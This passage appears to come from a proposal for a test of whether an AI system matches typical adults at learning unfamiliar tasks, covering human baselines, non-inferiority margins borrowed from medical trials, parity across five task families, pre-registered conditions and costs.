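Miller calls this reduction "free" because he expects even unrelated models to agree somewhat on which questions are hard. A machine and a person may agree much less, especially on tasks that suit people. If they didn't agree at all, pairing would produce no reduction, so the testers shouldn't count on one when they decide how many tasks to commission.

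### Comparing the machine with individuals

The human baseline is the average success rate of all the volunteers, including those who give up. It therefore describes a typical participant better than the ARC-AGI-3 baseline, which leaves out people who fail a level. The test needs 500 volunteers, each of whom comes for five sessions and attempts eight tasks from a different family each time. They make 20,000 attempts in all, ten for each of the 2,000 tasks. (The delayed lessons need a second visit.)

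The volunteers should resemble the adult population in age, education and experience with computers. Testers of general ability could also adopt the reporting requirements for human baselines in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology. *STREAM* asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the machine's.

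Besides the average, the testers would report the share of individuals the machine beat. This requires many tasks per person, because luck spreads out scores on short tests. Suppose people's true success rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and the machine's true rate is 62%. The machine is then better than 84% of people. It will seem better than about 72% of them if each person attempts nine tasks, and about 80% if each attempts forty.

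### A statistical test of parity

Doctors face a similar problem when a new treatment is cheaper or gentler than the standard one, and they use a non-inferiority test to find out whether it works about as well. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Choice of the Non-Inferiority Margin* (2005), the test is meant to show that the new treatment is worse by no more than a small amount, called the margin, which the researchers fix beforehand. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference, and the new treatment passes only if the whole interval lies above the margin. Some margin is necessary because ruling out any inferiority, however small, would take an infinitely large experiment.

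Finding no significant difference between machine and people is not enough to declare parity. Axelsson (2025) explains in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* that a study can miss a difference simply because it is too small. Even in medicine, researchers commonly overlook this. Of the 16 studies in *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, seven tested for a difference, found none that was significant, and claimed non-inferiority. Jones and Bergen's rule for passing the Turing test has the same weakness.

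With a margin of 10 points, testers would interpret results as follows.

| Machine minus people, 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|
| +2 to +12 | Parity, and the machine is ahead |
| −4 to +6 | Parity |
| −9 to −1 | Parity within the margin, although people are ahead |
| −16 to +4 | Undecided |
| −21 to −11 | The machine is worse by more than the margin |

The third row looks odd, but the European guideline accepts such a result as non-inferior and adds that anyone who finds it unacceptable has chosen the wrong margin. Ganju and Rom (2017), in *Non-inferiority versus superiority drug claims*, object that the usual rules favour the newcomer, because it can be slightly worse and still count as non-inferior but counts as superior if it is slightly better. A fair report would apply the margin in both directions and call people and the machine on a par whenever the whole interval lies within 10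 points of zero. It could also state which side is ahead.

Medical guidelines disagree about how to set the margin. Axelsson describes a widespread one that allows at most half the standard treatment's proven advantage over a placebo. The European guideline rejects margins set as a proportion of that advantage, because a large advantage doesn't make large losses unimportant. The European approach suits this test better. If people solve 50% of the tasks and a crude program solves 10%, half of people's lead is about 20 points, so a machine that solved only 30% could count as matching people.

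I would set the margin at 10 points in each family and 5 points overall. If people's true success rates within a family have a standard deviation of 15 points, a machine 10 points below average still does better than a quarter of people. It could not score much lower and still be at parity. Testers who can run only a few tasks must not widen the margin, because, as the European guideline points out, the size of a study doesn't change which differences matter.

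The guideline also recommends including a placebo group wherever possible, to confirm that the trial can detect a difference. For the same purpose, the testers would enter one simple, narrow system in each family, such as a program that searches at random or a small network trained on similar games. If that system also reached parity, the family would be useless as evidence of general ability. This check is necessary because a table of expected rewards matched university staff in the 2011 experiment.

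A second check uses only people. The testers divide the volunteers into two random halves and treat one half as the machine. If that half fails to reach parity with the other, something is wrong with the method. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* similarly compares two samples from the same model.

### Parity in every family

A good average can hide a serious failure. In this invented result, the machine is four points ahead of people overall.

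| Family | People | Machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-rule games | 55% | 85% | +30 |
| Altered games | 60% | 75% | +15 |
| Unreliable devices | 45% | 50% | +5 |
| Joint tasks | 50% | 47% | −3 |
| Delayed lessons | 40% | 13% | −27 |
| Average | 50% | 54% | +4 |

The proposal requires parity in all five families as well as overall, so a machine can't make up for forgetting most of what it learned a week ago by being excellent at games. *AGITB* (Šprogar, 2025) applies a similar rule to tests in which a system has to predict randomly generated streams of binary signals, and the system must satisfy all 13 requirements. Šprogar says that humans pass but concedes that nobody can verify this directly, because some tests require a comparison of internal states. A strict rule needs human data for every part, or it may require something that people can't do either.

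Under the strict rule, a machine that is really 10 points worse than people in any family has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. But the rule also makes a good machine more likely to fail. With 400 tasks per family and the figures in the pairing example, a machine exactly as able as people has a 97% chance of passing in one family and an 87% chance of passing in all five. If tasks by the same author are related, as in the example with a hundred authors, its chance of passing all five falls to about two in three. With only 55 tasks per family, it would have about a 0.25% chance of passing all five.

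Many people would also fail. If their true success rates in each family have a standard deviation of 15 points, and rates in different families correlate at 0.5, only about 43% of people score no more than 10 points below the average in all five. The rule therefore requires somewhat more than a typical person achieves. This is acceptable for a claim that a machine matches people across a range of tasks, but it means that failing in one family can't show that a machine lacks general intelligence.

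### Conditions fixed in advance

The testers publish the following conditions before anyone writes the final tasks:

1. The developer freezes the model and deposits a digital fingerprint of it. Only then does the lottery choose the tasks.
2. The model runs under two declared harnesses. One is a minimal interface that is the same for every company. The other is the general-purpose software, including memory, that the developer already sells to all its customers.
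3. The developer's software provides the main result, because it is closer to how the machine normally works. Naming it beforehand prevents the developer from choosing whichever harness did better.
4. Each person and each machine gets one first attempt at a task. The machine works in batches of eight and may keep its memory within a batch, since a volunteer also reaches the eighth task with seven behind them.
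5. The machine may spend at most $500 on a task, after which the attempt counts as a failure. GPT-6 Astra's best runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost less than this per game under both harnesses.
6. The developer states in writing whether it trained the model on public examples, on similar tasks, or on anything made with this test in mind.

Nobody can fully check the last statement. The testers can make preparation less useful by keeping two of the five families secret until the model is frozen, and by replacing them in the next round. A developer that refuses to make the statement can still enter its model, but the result supports a claim only about these tasks, not about unfamiliar ones.

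A single attempt leaves some noise in the score. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing evaluations, notes that a model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Unlike a person, a machine can repeat a task with its memory erased, so testers with enough money could run it several times and average the results, but they should never use the best run as the score.

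Testers can set the other conditions to preserve the essence of the game, a principle that Canaan and colleagues take from plans for football matches between robots and people. In those plans, a robot may not run much faster than a human. On the unreliable devices, the essence is learning from few trials, so a machine may take unlimited time to think but may not try the device more often than a person. On the joint tasks, a stranger is waiting for a reply, so the machine also needs a time limit.

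Careless testing would help the machine. Axelsson warns that badly delivered treatments tend to look alike, which biases a trial towards non-inferiority. Similarly, bored or confused volunteers lower the human baseline, and a company that runs its own human study has little reason to prevent this. Independent testers should therefore run the sessions, then analyse the results twice, once with all the data and once without volunteers who plainly weren't trying or machine runs that crashed. The machine must reach parity in both analyses. Axelsson describes a similar practice in medicine, where researchers analyse all the patients and then only those who completed the treatment.

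### Whether the score predicts anything

Chollet wrote that an ideal benchmark should establish how well its scores predict success on real-world tasks, and he proposed large studies of people, followed by studies of AI systems. This test would have a follow-up within six months. Employers who had no part in the test would supply about thirty things that new staff have to learn, such as a hotel's booking system or a laboratory's rules for labelling samples. The testers would record how quickly each AI system and each volunteer learned them, and compare those speeds with the test scores.

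The answer would be much more precise for people than for machines, because there are few AI systems to test. If the correlation were 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about 0.43 to 0.56 with 500 volunteers, but from 0.07 to 0.77 with twenty systems. Several of those twenty would also be versions of the same model, so the testers would have to pool results over several years before they could say much about machines. They should also check whether the test predicts learning better than a model's size, release date or score on an ordinary benchmark does. If it doesn't, the expensive test adds nothing.

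### What each result will mean

Axelsson also warns of "spin" in reports of inconclusive trials. To limit it, the testers, the developer and some known critics would sign a table like this one before the test.

| Result | What it will count as showing |
|---|---|
| Parity overall and in every family | The system learns unfamiliar tasks of these five kinds about as well as a typical adult |
| Parity overall but not in every family | Parity only in the families where the system reached it |
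| Parity only with the developer's software | The claim applies to the product, not to the model with a minimal interface |
| An undecided interval | Nothing yet, and the testers may run one extension whose size and analysis they fixed beforehand |
| Worse than people by more than the margin | The system doesn't match people under these conditions, though it may still have general ability |
| A narrow program also reaches parity | That family is faulty, and nobody may cite it for or against any system |
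| Parity, but no link with real learning | The claim about these tasks stands, and any inference to work lapses |

The signatures matter most for the first and fifth rows. A critic who thinks even full parity would show nothing should say so before the test and name a result that would change their mind. A developer who plans to blame failure on the test conditions should object to them before signing. People can still change their positions afterwards, but readers can use the table to see who has.

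### Costs and conflicting aims

A test of this size would be expensive. At the rates the ARC-AGI-3 volunteers received, 2,500 sessions averaging four successes each would cost between $340,000 and $400,000, not counting the return visits and the rent. Running a model as expensive as GPT-6 Astra on 2,000 tasks under both harnesses would cost about $1.6 million if each task cost as much to run as an ARC-AGI-3 game. Writing the tasks would probably cost even more. The ARC Prize Foundation kept about one in three of the games it tested, and at that rate, 2,000 tasks would require about 6,000 candidates.

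The testers also can't spread these costs over many years, because the tasks may not stay secret after the first round. Publishing the tasks would let critics look for faults, but the tasks could not then be reused. Testing several companies' frozen models in the same week would spread the cost across those models, but the next round would need new tasks and new volunteers.

Every round of testing needs its own human baseline. Comparing each new machine with the last one that reached parity would save money, but small shortfalls could add up. Axelsson describes this danger in medicine, where each new treatment may be slightly worse than the one before. If the first machine were 8 points worse than people, and the next two were each 8 points worse than their predecessor, all three would be within the margin, but the third would be 24 points worse than people.

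Software could write some of the tasks. Chollet warned that if one fixed program generates them all, a developer can work out how it works and prepare for everything it produces. He suggested a "teacher" program that keeps learning as it sets tasks for the systems under test. But its tasks would then depend on what AI systems can do, which would defeat the purpose of the lottery. A more modest use of software, such as producing variants of tasks that people wrote, would be safer, provided the analysis treats the variants as related.

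If there isn't enough money for five families, I would run two families of 400 tasks rather than five of 160, and limit the claim to the two kinds of learning tested. A precise answer about two kinds is more useful than an inconclusive one about five. The risk is that people will quote the result without mentioning how little it covers.

Testers must also decide how far to tilt the test towards people. No single setting is best, because a heavier tilt makes parity more convincing but failure less informative. Using both harnesses partly solves this, since parity would be most impressive with the minimal interface and failure would be hardest to explain away with the developer's own software. The result is least decisive when a machine fails with the minimal interface but succeeds with the developer's software, as Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. Testers would then have to judge how much of the success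 came from the software, and the follow-up on real tasks would be their best evidence.
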